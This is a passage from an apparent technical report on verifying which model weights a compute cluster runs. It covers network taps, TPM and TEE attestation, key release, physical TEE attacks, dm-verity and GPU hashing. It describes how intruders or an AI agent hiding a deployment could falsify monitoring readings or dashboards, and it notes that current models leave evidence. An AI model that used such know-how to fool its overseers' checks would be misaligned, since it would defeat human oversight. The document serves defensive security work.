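Traffic volume is another difficulty. If all 1,000 hosts restart and load 140 GB each within ten minutes, the taps carry 233 GB per second. The checking machine cannot slow the traffic or have a lost packet resent, and if it uses a single hash for the whole file, one lost packet makes the file fail the check. If it instead stores the whole 1.1 GB hash tree, it can verify blocks in any order and report which ones it missed. When traffic is too heavy to check in full, it can verify a random share of the blocks from every host.

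The largest gap is that weights can reach the accelerators without crossing the network. A host that loads them from its own drive, or from a copy in its memory, produces no traffic for the network tap to capture. Removing the local drives helps, because the host must then fetch everything over the network after each restart. The operator also has to put a tap on every link into the host, including the management network.

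### Tampering below the operating system

In October 2026 Eclypsium, working with NVIDIA, demonstrated an attack on the layers that these routes rely on. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Eclypsium, 2026) reports that compromising the infrastructure could change a model's reasoning without traditional security controls detecting it. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes two cases. In one, the researchers remotely altered weights so that a model gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Such an attack took less than a minute, and users would not notice it.

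*Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) lists the layers that Eclypsium considers exposed, including memory controllers, management processors, input/output devices, and ordinary software and firmware, though the host machine is the easiest target. Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), says that a component with enough privileges can change the weights in memory after the normal verification has finished. The company calls the result an "integrity gap" between the loaded file and the state that produces the answers.

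If an attacker took over the management controller and used it to alter weights in memory, the hash of the file on disk would not change. Reading memory might expose the alteration, but only through a route that the attacker does not control. The attacker could also falsify any reading that the checking machine takes through the management controller, so the operator should not use that controller to read memory.

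何 reports that two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong protection of memory access blocks these attack paths. The two positions are compatible, because the demonstration shows what a privileged component can do and NVIDIA's reply is about how hard it is to gain that privilege. That difficulty depends on whether the cluster has the protections switched on.

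Copilot worked because a card on a 2004 bus could read all of the host's physical memory. Modern servers can restrict each device to certain regions of memory, which stops a malicious card from altering weights but can also prevent a monitoring card from reading the memory it needs to check. The host's operating system usually sets these restrictions, so an intruder who controls it may be able to choose what the monitoring card can read. Attestation is meant to avoid this problem by having protected hardware in the host sign the measurements.

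An AI agent that wants to hide a deployment has the same reasons as a human intruder to interfere with the channel. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, an article for METR, Rein (2026) observes that current AI systems still seem fairly bad at concealment, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning. But tools for observing an adversarial agent help only if the agent cannot subvert them, so Rein argues that operators should treat everything an agent produces as untrusted input, and the systems that record and display it as "security-critical infrastructure".

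Rein's argument is mainly about records of what agents do, but it applies equally to hash checks. It covers the taps, cards and controllers that collect the bytes, as well as the screen on which staff read the results. An agent that can edit the web page listing 1,000 matches can change what staff see without falsifying any reading. Operators often give agents access to such pages to help with maintenance, but read access is enough for that.

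### Properties of a good channel

Every route has some weakness, so an operator will usually need two that fail in different ways. Five properties are worth testing in each.

1. The channel is read-only. An optical splitter cannot alter a host, and neither can a drive reader fitted with a write blocker, a device that lets only read commands through. A DMA card can, and Petroni and colleagues planned to explore using theirs to repair damaged kernels. If someone took over the software of 1,000 such cards, they could rewrite the memory of the whole cluster.
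2. The reading is fresh. It begins after the checking machine asks, at a time the host cannot predict, and the bytes come from the drive itself and not from a copy that the operating system keeps in memory.
3. The reading is bound to a particular machine. Staff can trace each cable and record which port belongs to which host. A simple test is to switch off host 417 and request its weights. If they still arrive, they are coming from somewhere else.
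4. The reading is complete. It covers every drive in the host, and the checking machine accounts for each drive's full capacity, including blocks that belong to no listed file. At 3 GB per second, a 4 TB drive takes 22 minutes to read in full, so the operator may do this weekly and read only the weight files each night.
5. The channel is noisy when cut. The checking machine expects a signal from every card and tap at short intervals, and raises an alarm when one stops. The operator can test this by unplugging a random cable every few weeks and timing how long staff take to respond.

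## Measurements signed by the hardware itself

Attestation lets the checking machine receive evidence through a suspect host without trusting the host's software. A chip in the host signs a report of what the host has loaded, and the checking machine verifies the signature. An intruder who controls the operating system can withhold the report but cannot alter it without invalidating the signature. This method requires the operator to trust the chip, its manufacturer and everyone who can open the host's case.

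### Measured boot

A server starts in stages, each of which loads the next. Many servers contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security chip with its own keys and a set of protected registers. Software cannot write a chosen value into one of these registers. It can only extend the register, which means replacing the old value with a hash of that value and a new measurement:

new = H(old ‖ measurement)

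H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and ‖ again joins two values. A measured boot uses this operation at every stage.

1. When the server powers on, a small piece of fixed code runs first. It hashes the firmware, extends the register with the result (m₁) and starts the firmware.
2. The firmware hashes the boot loader, extends the register with m₂ and starts the boot loader.
3. The boot loader does the same for the operating system's kernel, adding m₃.

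If the register starts at zero, it now holds H(H(H(0 ‖ m₁) ‖ m₂) ‖ m₃). If an intruder has replaced the boot loader, the firmware hashes the altered loader before running it, so the register already holds the wrong value when the intruder's code takes over. To restore the expected value, the intruder would have to find a second preimage for SHA-256. Restarting the server resets the register, but the fixed code then measures everything again.

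The host also keeps an ordinary log of the measurements. The log needs no protection, because the checking machine can recompute the chain from it and compare the result with the register. If someone has edited the log, the two values differ.

The kernel can continue the chain of measurements after start-up. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes a Linux feature, the Integrity Measurement Architecture, that hashes files as the system opens them and extends a register with each result. If the operator's policy includes the weight files, their hashes enter the signed record too. However, because the kernel does this hashing, an intruder who exploits a flaw in it after start-up can make it record a false hash for the weights. Measured boot would not reveal this, because it shows only which kernel started.

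### Requesting and checking a report

To check host 417, the checking machine goes through five steps.

1. It sends the host a nonce.
2. The host's software passes the nonce to the chip, which signs it together with the register values.
3. The host returns the signed report, the log and the chip's certificates.
4. The checking machine verifies the signature and the chain of certificates, ending at its own stored copy of the manufacturer's root certificate. It also confirms that the nonce is the one it sent and that the manufacturer has not revoked any certificate.
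5. It recomputes the register from the log and compares every measurement with the expected value.

The nonce stops host 417 from reusing an old report, but not from presenting a new report from host 416 as its own. To prevent this, the operator can record each chip's public key when installing the server, and accept a report for host 417 only if host 417's own chip signed it.

The expected values need as much care as the reference hashes of the weights. An operator who builds the hosts' software can compute the expected values for it directly. For prebuilt firmware, the operator usually has to accept the vendor's values, which identify the firmware but don't show that it is safe. Every update changes some measurements, so a planned upgrade sets off 1,000 alarms if nobody registers the new values first.

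Moving these reports to post-quantum signatures is harder than moving a manifest, because a chip's key often depends on a secret that the manufacturer fused into the silicon. The operator may have to replace a chip that supports only older signature methods.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment reduces how much software the operator has to trust after start-up. In the common form for servers, the processor runs a whole virtual machine in encrypted memory. The host's operating system and the hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, never hold the keys. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. An older Intel system, SGX, protects only a single program.

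The processor measures the virtual machine when it starts. *C8s* (2026) describes a design in which the processor measures the firmware, kernel, initial files and user programs before the guest operating system runs. In principle, even an entirely hostile host then cannot read or change the protected software.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) describes a report of about 1 KB, with a 64-byte field that software in the virtual machine can fill. That field has exactly enough room for a 32-byte nonce and the 32-byte SHA-256 hash of the weights. Reports from 1,000 hosts would total about 1 MB, whereas reading every host's copy of the weights would involve 140 TB of data.

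The processor signs those 64 bytes without checking them. Its signature shows that the measured virtual machine supplied the value, but a program that always supplied the approved hash would get an equally valid signature. So the hash can be trusted only if the program that supplied it can be. Imamura suggests making the whole model server open source, so that a verifier can read the code to confirm that the server hashes the weights it loads.

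Measurements can also leave out data that affects security. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes an attack called BadAML. A host gives each virtual machine tables that describe its hardware. These tables can contain small programs, which the guest kernel runs with access to all the guest's memory. A hostile host could use these programs to change protected data. Intel's start-up firmware measures the tables if the operator configures it correctly, but according to the review, Google's cloud published no signed reference values for them.

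### What an accelerator's report covers

The processor's protection ends at the link to the accelerators, which do most of the model's arithmetic. NVIDIA extended this protection to its GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. NVIDIA has published few details of how this works, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting messages between the H100 and its driver.

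Each GPU has a unique key that NVIDIA fuses in during manufacture. The GPU derives a second key from this one and its firmware measurements, and signs its reports with the derived key. A verifier follows a chain of five certificates to NVIDIA's root and then examines the report, which contains 64 records. Each record holds the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's list of acceptable values for the driver and firmware versions in use, and checks each record against it.

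A GPU report shows that a genuine NVIDIA chip is running approved firmware in its protected mode, but not which model it has loaded. This procedure does not hash the model's weights, and NVIDIA's lists could not contain the right values anyway, because the company does not know which models its customers have approved.

| Signed report | What it covers | Does it include the weights? |
|---|---|---|
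| TPM in an ordinary host | Firmware, boot loader and kernel | Only if the kernel hashes the weight files and extends a register |
| Processor, for a protected virtual machine | The virtual machine's starting software, plus 64 bytes of its choice | Only if that software hashes the weights and fills in the result |
| NVIDIA GPU | GPU firmware and configuration | No |

The weights have to enter the record through software on the processor, which hashes them, puts the hash in the processor's report and sends the weights to the GPU over an encrypted link. The GPU's report then shows that the other end of the link is a genuine GPU in protected mode. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation also encrypts the links between GPUs. The 140 GB model needs these encrypted links because it does not fit on one 80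 GB H100, and the machine that Gu and colleagues tested could protect only one GPU at a time.

Gu and colleagues also looked for gaps in the H100's protection. Turning on the protected mode hid nearly all the GPU's control registers from the host, but 1,042 fields still returned values, and NVIDIA has not documented what all of them do. The contents of commands to the GPU were encrypted, but some of the data for managing the command queue was not, so a hostile host might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The researchers did not show that anyone could use this to swap a model's weights. They could not determine whether the main path for ordinary GPU programs was secure, because NVIDIA's software for it is closed-source.

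### Binding a model to the report

Several research systems from 2026 put a hash of the weights into the signed record. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, wanted people who distrust one another to be able to run a language model on their combined private data. Each of them needs to know which model handles the data. Software inside a protected virtual machine therefore hashes the weights and produces

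σ = Sign(H(weights), nonce)

where the signing key belongs to the trusted execution environment. The hash covers the base model together with its adapter, so an approved base model with an unapproved adapter would not match. For each answer, the system can also sign a hash of the system prompt, the input, the output and the model's measurement. This covers prompts that arrive over the network, which a hash of files on disk would miss.

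Duddu and He tested the system on an Intel server with one H100, using models with seven to nine billion weights. Hashing the weights took 58 to 65 seconds. At two bytes per weight and the same speed, hashing the 140 GB model would take about nine minutes, a noticeable delay for a service that starts new copies on demand. The processor's signatures and the smaller hashes for each answer added at most 0.18 per cent to the running time. To save more time, the software can generate its own signing key, have the processor attest to it once and use it to sign all later answers.

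The system hashes the weights once, at start-up, and every later signature reuses that hash. *KNOX* (2026), a system for monitoring AI agents, likewise hashes the weights once per run and ties each input and output to that hash. Neither design would detect a later change to the weights in memory.

Imamura also proposes a way to attest to a model's test results. A public testing program would evaluate the model inside a trusted execution environment and produce a report containing the weights' hash and the scores. The operator would not have to trust whoever ran the tests, as they would with a signed statement from an evaluation team. A developer could still run many tests and publish only the good results, so Imamura advises whoever relies on the scores to specify the tests in advance. His prototype checked a short Python program, not a language model.

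### Releasing keys only to approved software

An operator can also use attestation to decide whether a host may load the model. The operator stores the weights encrypted, and a key server releases the decryption key only to a host with an acceptable attestation report. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes this exchange.

1. A small program starts inside a trusted execution environment and copies in the encrypted weights.
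2. It creates a temporary pair of keys and requests an attestation report that includes the public one.
3. The key server checks the report against its list of approved software.
4. If the report passes, the key server encrypts the model's decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it back.

Only the program that holds the temporary private key can read the reply, so an intruder who relays somebody else's valid report gets nothing useful.

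This arrangement helps prevent and detect the unauthorised use of approved weights, which ordinary hash checks cannot do. An engineer who copies the encrypted file to another host cannot run it there unless the key server approves that host. The server also logs each key release, so if 1,000 hosts each started the model once and the log contains 1,001 releases, the operator should investigate.

Key release does not stop anyone from running a different model, because an intruder can bring unencrypted weights and load them with ordinary software. To prevent that, the accelerators would have to accept work only from a program that refuses unapproved weights.

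Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design that partly does this. A small trusted loader runs in a separate virtual machine, between the accelerators and the much larger program that serves requests. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build server after several engineers have reviewed the code. This requirement applies to programs, so the operator would need to add a similar one for weights.

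Anthropic described this as early research and said not all accelerators fully support confidential computing. It planned to use a TPM to attest to the loader, while relying on its compute providers to secure the buildings and the hypervisor. This setup would still stop an intruder who has taken over the main serving program, but not one who controls the hypervisor.

The key server becomes an attractive target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that someone who takes over an administrator's cloud account could edit the rules and obtain the key. Running the key server on the model owner's machine avoids this, but that machine is harder to build securely. The operator must also remove old versions of the loader from the approved list, since an adversary could otherwise start a version with a known flaw and still receive the key. For especially risky models, the report suggests keeping the key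 server offline except when a host needs to load the weights.

In September 2026, OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for rules of this kind. The manifest identifies the weights and lists the acceptable software measurements, and both the company that built the model and the custodian who runs the key server sign it. Protected software must renew its permission regularly. If the permission lapses, the software must stop serving the model and erase the key.

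The public demonstration shows only that the key-release rules work as written, not that any hardware enforces them. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE describes the run in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The key server released a key when it received the approved measurement and refused when the measurement changed, but the attestation evidence was synthetic, the key was a placeholder and no model was involved. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the 91 accompanying tests passed but did not check GPU signatures.

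OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. This is better evidence, but it comes from the company that designed the format. Pogorelec also points out that a signature can be valid even if an attacker has extracted the signing key from the chip.

### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that can defeat a server's trusted execution environment using cheap equipment and physical access to the server. In each, the researchers placed a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and a memory module.

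| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Redirected memory traffic to read and alter protected data on Intel SGX, and defeated attestation on AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted a key that signs Intel SGX reports in under 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted Intel keys that could sign false SGX and TDX reports, and a program's signing key from an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine |

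TEE.fail was the most serious attack for current servers because it worked on newer memory and on TDX. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weakness to the way these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted bytes, so someone watching the traffic can recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them. Earlier Intel chips used a stronger method but could protect only 512 MB. Intel gave up some of that protection to reach 1 TB, which is enough for a large model.

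The researchers bought second-hand equipment and assembled the interposer with simple soldering tools, whereas earlier work had estimated the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. They also needed control of the server's operating system. An intruder with only network access could not carry out the attack, and neither could an AI agent without a person's help. An employee who administers the hosts and can enter the server room might be able to.

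Chuang and colleagues extracted the signing key from an Intel machine that passed every official check as fully up to date, which let them sign any report. They also presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own, and ran AI workloads without protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation. An adversary with such a key could sign a report containing the approved model's hash while running any other model.

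Neither Intel nor AMD plans to fix the weakness. SecurityWeek reported that both published advisories but regard physical attacks of this kind as outside what their products promise to prevent. Intel told the researchers that an update could not change the part of the processor that encrypts memory, so existing servers will probably remain vulnerable as long as they are in use.

Flaws in software or firmware are easier to repair. Unmitigated Risk lists several, including CacheWarp, which in 2023 became the first software attack to break SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. In February 2025 Google found that AMD processors could accept malicious microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the latest version of AMD's report records which protections against known flaws were active when the virtual machine started and which are active now. A checking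 machine can use this to reject hosts that lack a fix.

Since the physical attacks became public, some users of trusted execution environments have started checking where a processor is as well as what it runs. Chuang and colleagues describe services that verify that a machine is in a secure cloud data centre, and stricter ones that accept only listed processors. Intel has published a format called Platform Ownership Endorsement that lets a data centre operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. In the review, the Ritual engineer considered this the most important upcoming development, but noted that Intel had not yet released the tools for using it.

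An operator with its own cluster can already keep such a list by recording each chip's key at installation. A key extracted from a second-hand server would then be useless because it would not be on the list. The adversary would have to open every one of the operator's hosts whose reports it wanted to falsify, because each stolen key would work only for the host it came from.

### Trusting the chip maker

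Attestation is probably good enough for an operator who guards the building and trusts the chip maker. The Ritual engineer, whose review is highly critical of current systems, still considers a well-guarded data centre a reasonable defence for most purposes. Google's data centres, for example, have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical security. An attacker would have to bring in equipment, install it on a live server and collect the results without anyone noticing. Imamura reaches a similar conclusion and recommends running attested services at a cloud provider with no reason to cheat either side.

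This argument works only if the person guarding the server is not the person under suspicion. When a regulator wants proof of what the operator is running, the operator controls the building and has as much time with the hardware as it likes. A company that owns 1,000 servers full of accelerators can also easily afford the equipment, which costs less than $1,000.

Governments can also compel companies to cooperate in secret. The review notes that the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023. These letters demand records and usually forbid the recipient to mention the demand. The review suggests that a government could use such powers to obtain chips' secret keys from their manufacturer, but describes this as speculation.

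The same doubt underlies Cankaya's rule that rival states should rely only on chips they have made themselves. He does not expect these states to trust commercial manufacturers to resist foreign governments, or even their own. Inspection would not rule out sabotage, because researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip during manufacture by changing only the distribution of impurities in the silicon, which adds no components and is almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Arms control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronic equipment that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

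He therefore recommends that researchers give much lower priority to mutually trusted processors. In his alternative, each state brings its own computer, both computers examine the same evidence, and a result leaves the building only if they agree. The parts that both sides have to trust are simple optical ones, such as splitters, which either side can take apart and inspect. The system still needs physical security.

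Cankaya's system is still a draft, and he has asked specialists to find mistakes in it. His objection to shared chips is convincing for treaties, where each side has the resources of a state and a strong motive to cheat. It is much weaker for a company worried about its own staff, intruders and AI agents, who are unlikely to have sabotaged a chip at the factory. Such a company can use attestation on every host and compare the results with a check that does not depend on the same chips, such as tapping the storage network optically or occasionally removing a drive and reading it.

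## From the file on disk to the model in memory

A host can run the wrong model even if the checking machine has read the right file, because checking and loading are separate events. The fifth premise, that the hashed file is what runs, fails if something changes between the check and the load, an interval called the time-of-check gap.

Suppose the checking machine reads host 417's weight file at 2 a.m. and the host restarts at 9 a.m. An intruder has seven hours to replace the file before the host loads it. The intruder could also swap the file only for the minute when the host loads its weights, then restore the approved file. The other model would stay in accelerator memory, and if the host then ran for a month without restarting, all 30 nightly hashes would match. Even hourly checks lasting a minute each would overlap with only about one in 30 such swaps.

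Loading software can also leave a gap between the hashed file and the model in memory. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, by two researchers at Intel Labs, is largely about closing this gap, yet its sample loader hashes a file and then opens it again by name to load it. Anyone who replaces the file between the two reads defeats the check. A safer loader reads the file once into memory that no other program can write to, hashes that copy and builds the model from it.

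### What happens to the weights during loading

The bytes in accelerator memory are rarely a plain copy of the file. vLLM runs a separate worker process for each GPU, and each worker loads its own share of the weights. According to PyTorch's guide to using quantised models with vLLM, vLLM cuts slices out of each array in host memory and copies each slice to its assigned GPU.

An operator might split a weight matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns across four accelerators, giving each a quarter of the columns. If the file stores the matrix row by row at two bytes per weight, each accelerator's slice consists of 8,192 separate runs of 4,096 bytes in the file. Nobody can compute a slice's hash from the hash of the whole file. If the operator moves the same model to eight accelerators, every slice changes, and so does its hash.

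Loading can also change the numbers themselves. vLLM's documentation notes that some features quantise the weights while the program sets up the model. In *ASCEND-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) ran Llama-3-8B on a Huawei accelerator that does not support bfloat16, the format of the published weights, so the software converted them to float16 during loading. Both formats use two bytes per weight but divide the bits differently. The number 1 is 3F80 in bfloat16 and 3C00 in float16 (in hexadecimal), so a hash of the loaded weights could not match a hash of the file.

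| Stage | What the operator can hash | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| File in storage | The whole file or its blocks | The signed manifest |
| Read into host memory | Each block as it arrives | The signed root of the hash tree |
| Slices for each accelerator | Each slice | Hashes of the same slices of the approved file |
| Quantised or converted weights | The new arrays | Hashes from a trial load on a clean machine |
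| Weights in accelerator memory | The arrays where they lie | The slice or trial-load hashes for that accelerator |
| Adapters and later updates | The added or changed arrays | A signed entry for each permitted change |

Publishers don't supply most of these later reference hashes, so the operator has to load the approved file on a clean machine with the same software version, settings and number of accelerators, then hash the weights held in each accelerator. One set of reference hashes works for all 1,000 hosts if they are identical, but a software update may require a new set. Quantising the weights once in advance, instead of during loading, avoids the mismatches that Liu and Tsai found between builds.

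### Hashing a file as a program opens it

Linux can narrow the gap by hashing a file when a program opens it, before the program can read the contents. The kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) does this, and can add the hashes of weight files to a host's signed record. According to Red Hat, IMA has been in the kernel since version 2.6.30.

The IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* describes three uses for these hashes. Measurement logs each hash so that another machine can verify it. Appraisal compares the hash with a stored hash or signature and denies access to the file if the two do not match. Audit copies the hash to the ordinary system log for later investigation. An operator should use appraisal to block a wrong file, and measurement to give the checking machine evidence that appraisal was working.

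Appraisal protects weight files properly only if the operator signs them. With a plain stored hash, Linux updates the hash after a program writes to the file, so an intruder's edit would receive a new, matching hash. Any edit invalidates a signature, and an intruder cannot make a new one if the private key is stored elsewhere. Appraisal also ignores file names, so a withdrawn model with a valid signature would pass under the current model's name unless the operator adds the withdrawn model's hash to the kernel's list of blocked files.

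A gap remains between hashing the file and loading it. At 2 GB per second, IMA needs 70 seconds to hash 140 GB, and the program then has to read the file again. Linux prevents changes to executable programs during this interval by refusing to run a program that is open for writing and refusing writes to one that is running. Weight files are data, so this rule does not protect them. In a message archived by Openwall (2008), one of IMA's developers said they wanted similar assurance that "the file measured is the same file read".

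IMA records an "open writers" violation if a program opens a file for reading while another has it open for writing, and a "time of measure, time of use" violation if one opens a file for writing while another is reading it. In an exchange archived by Openwall (2025), kernel developers confirmed that IMA looks for violations in all regular files and that whoever verifies the host remotely can see them in the record. The IMA policy still has to include the weight files.

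A violation shows only that someone could have changed the file. A download program that keeps the file open too long would produce the same record. But on a host that never needs to write to its weight files, any violation is worth investigating. The number of records means little, because a change described in the Linux kernel's *integrity-v6.15* limits how many the kernel writes each time a program opens a file for reading.

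These records cover only writes that the host's own kernel handles. If the weights are on shared storage, another machine can change them after the host has hashed them. The host may then load the changed bytes, since a 140 GB file may not stay in its memory between hashing and loading. By default, IMA also does not log a hash it has already recorded. If a host loads the approved model, then another one, then the approved one again, the log has two entries and does not show which model was loaded last, so it is weak evidence of what is running now. IMA also does not detect changes to a file's contents in memory after the first access, which its documentation places outside its scope.

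### Checking every block as the host reads it

The kernel feature dm-verity closes the gap between hashing and reading by making them one operation. When the serving program requests part of a weight file, the kernel verifies each block against the hash tree before passing it on. If a block does not match, the read fails. The check therefore also catches changes made to the storage after the host starts, once the host reads the affected blocks.

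A host with the right root hash could still load altered weights if it uses either of two options described in the Linux kernel documentation. One logs a corrupted block but still delivers it. The other verifies each block only the first time the host reads it from the drive, which saves processor time but detects only tampering that happened while the system was off. The operator must therefore verify the whole configuration as well as the root hash.

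Tinfoil's Modelwrap tool applies dm-verity to models that run in trusted execution environments, without requiring changes to the serving program. It puts the root hash into the kernel's start-up settings, which the processor measures. The attestation report therefore commits the machine to specific weights before the machine reads any of them, and dm-verity enforces that commitment as the weights load.

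To prepare a model, Modelwrap downloads a specific version from Hugging Face, verifies the files against the site's checksums and arranges them in a standard order. It packs them into a read-only disk image and builds the hash tree. Anyone can repeat this with a public model and compare the root hash with the one in the attestation report. If the model is private, users can confirm only that they are getting the same model each time, or that its root hash matches one they already trust.

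Tinfoil tested Modelwrap on three models, from 549 MB to 554 GB. Preparing them took from five seconds to 13 minutes 25 seconds. Loading from a fast solid-state drive, with nothing already in memory, took about 80 per cent longer than without verification. Once the weights were in GPU memory, there was no further overhead. These are the vendor's own figures. At 3 GB per second, an 80 per cent increase would raise the loading time of the 140 GB model from 47 seconds to 84.

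Tinfoil expects Linux 6.19 to improve cold reads by roughly 35 per cent. The penalty would fall to about 33 per cent if that figure refers to speed, or about 17 per cent if it refers to time. Either would matter little for a model that runs for weeks, but could matter for a service that starts new copies whenever demand rises.

Tinfoil argues that checking a signature before loading is weaker, because a hostile hypervisor could alter the disk after the check. This is a fair criticism of a check that reads the file separately. But the company goes too far when it concludes that a matching root hash shows exactly which weights are running. dm-verity guarantees only that reads from one disk return the right bytes. Someone must also examine the measured software to establish that it takes its weights only from that disk, and not from another source such as a download or an adapter.

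### Changes after loading

dm-verity adds no overhead after loading because it no longer checks anything. A model may then serve requests for weeks, and its weights in memory can change during that time without any change to the files on disk.

Some of these changes are ordinary features. For example, vLLM can add an adapter to a running server in response to a network request. Its documentation warns that this is a security risk and shouldn't be used in production except in an isolated, fully trusted environment. The operator has to turn the feature on, so the simplest protection is to leave it off and include that setting in the host's measured configuration. A hash of the base weights in memory still matches if the server keeps the adapter separate, but merging the adapter into the base model changes the hash of every matrix it modifies.

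During reinforcement learning, the training system in a research cluster may send each new version of the weights straight to the memory of the running servers, so the checking machine has no file to hash. Instead, the training system would have to sign a hash of every update, and the servers would have to verify it before applying the update.

An intruder can also tamper with the weights directly. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* lists possible routes, including software flaws that corrupt GPU memory, malicious devices with direct memory access and abuse of the update mechanism. Eclypsium has demonstrated this kind of tampering.

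Restarting each host daily and loading the weights through dm-verity would limit how long such a change lasted. Each host would lose 84 seconds per restart plus the time to start the software, which is little more than 0.1 per cent of the day. But an intruder who still had access could repeat the change after the restart.

### Hashing weights in accelerator memory

Hashing the weights in the accelerator's memory would detect both loading errors and later tampering. This is harder than hashing a file because live memory has no fixed order. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) explains that PyTorch keeps each array of weights in one continuous stretch of GPU memory but may place different arrays far apart. Their positions depend on which spaces were free at the time, so two hosts can hold the same weights in different places.

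Padding can also change the hash. Software often enlarges an array to a size that the hardware handles efficiently, for example by extending a vocabulary of 32,001 entries to 32,064. If the extra space contains bytes left over from earlier work, the array's hash may differ after every restart. The hashing program must skip this space or require it to contain zeros. It must also leave out the intermediate results that share the accelerator's memory and change with every request.

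Gan and Ghodsi wrote programs that hash weights on the GPU. Thousands of threads work in parallel, each hashing a block of 8,192 bytes, and further threads combine these hashes in pairs until one hash is left. The table compares their three designs on GPT2-XL, the largest model they tested, which has 1.6 billion weights and took up 8.6 GB.

| Design | Method | Extra GPU memory | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
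| Coalesced | Copy every array into one continuous block, then hash the block | 8.6 GB | Slightly slower than in-place |
| Per-layer | Hash each array separately, then combine the results | 54 MB | Usually slowest, especially with many small arrays |
| In-place | Use a table of addresses to hash every array where it lies | 54 MB | Usually fastest |

The coalesced design would need another 140 GB of memory for the example model, which most operators could not spare. If the ratio were the same as for GPT2-XL, the in-place design would need about 0.9 GB across all the accelerators. The per-layer design is useful for finding which part of a model has changed, for instance after fine-tuning that was supposed to affect only a few layers.

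The in-place design was between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on the host's processor. The speedup was largest for SHA-3, a newer standard hash function. It was smaller for SHA-256, at up to 30 times on the main test GPU and 52 times on a data-centre GPU, because modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256. Gan and Ghodsi also confirmed that four types of GPU produced identical hashes, which an operator with mixed hardware would need.

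Part of the speed-up probably comes from the hash tree rather than the GPU. The 64-core processor in the comparison ran an ordinary sequential hash, which cannot divide one stream of data among cores. With a tree, 16 cores hashing 2 GB per second each could process 140 GB in a little over four seconds. The better argument for hashing on the GPU is that it checks the bytes after they arrive there, so it still works when the host uses GPUDirect, an NVIDIA technology that can send weights from storage to the GPU while bypassing the processor, where an ordinary check would look for them.

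Gan and Ghodsi also implemented lattice hashing, which suits models that change often. It hashes each block together with its position and adds the results:

H = h(1 ‖ M₁) + h(2 ‖ M₂) + … + h(k ‖ Mₖ) mod q

Here M₁ to Mₖ are the blocks, and h outputs many small numbers, each of which the method adds separately. Because each block is hashed with its position, rearranging the blocks changes the total. If an update changes only block 2, the program subtracts the old h(2 ‖ M₂) and adds the new one, without reading the other blocks. This shortcut is for recording an authorised update, but to detect tampering, the program still has to hash all the blocks again.

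*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* extends the idea to models spread over several GPUs. Each GPU hashes its own shard, and the system combines the results into one tree. The paper claims that this reduces the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, and elsewhere claims less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which would require hashing over 1,000 GB per second. High-end accelerators can read their memory that fast, but the paper gives no measurements showing that they can hash that fast.

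For models too large for one GPU, the paper also proposes loading, hashing and deleting one piece at a time. This can verify a file, but the host must load the pieces again before using them, so the hash doesn't establish which weights will run. An operator should use this method only to check stored copies. To check the model that will run, the operator should hash the shards in place on the accelerators that will run them.

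### Who controls the hashing program

A hash computed on an accelerator is only as trustworthy as the software that starts the computation. In both of these designs, host software launches the hashing program and gives it the location of the weights. A compromised host could replace the program or direct it to a clean copy of the approved weights. The accelerators have room for such a copy, since four with 80 GB each have 320 GB in total, enough for two copies of the example model.

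Gan and Ghodsi assume that the person running the check is honest and that any tampering happens before the weights reach the GPU. Those assumptions are reasonable for a company worried about a poisoned download, but not for an operator looking for an intruder on the host. The Intel researchers want protected hardware to attest to the hashing, but this depends on TDX Connect, which would extend the protection of Intel's virtual machines to accelerators. Their comparison of present and future capabilities lists both hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as future capabilities.

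Dhar and colleagues designed Ascend-CC to work without trusting the host. It changes the firmware of Huawei's Ascend 910A accelerator so that the chip itself protects and checks the model.

1. The model's owner agrees on a secret key with the accelerator and uses it to encrypt the weights and the small programs that perform operations such as matrix multiplication. The owner also attaches authentication codes, which nobody can produce without the key.
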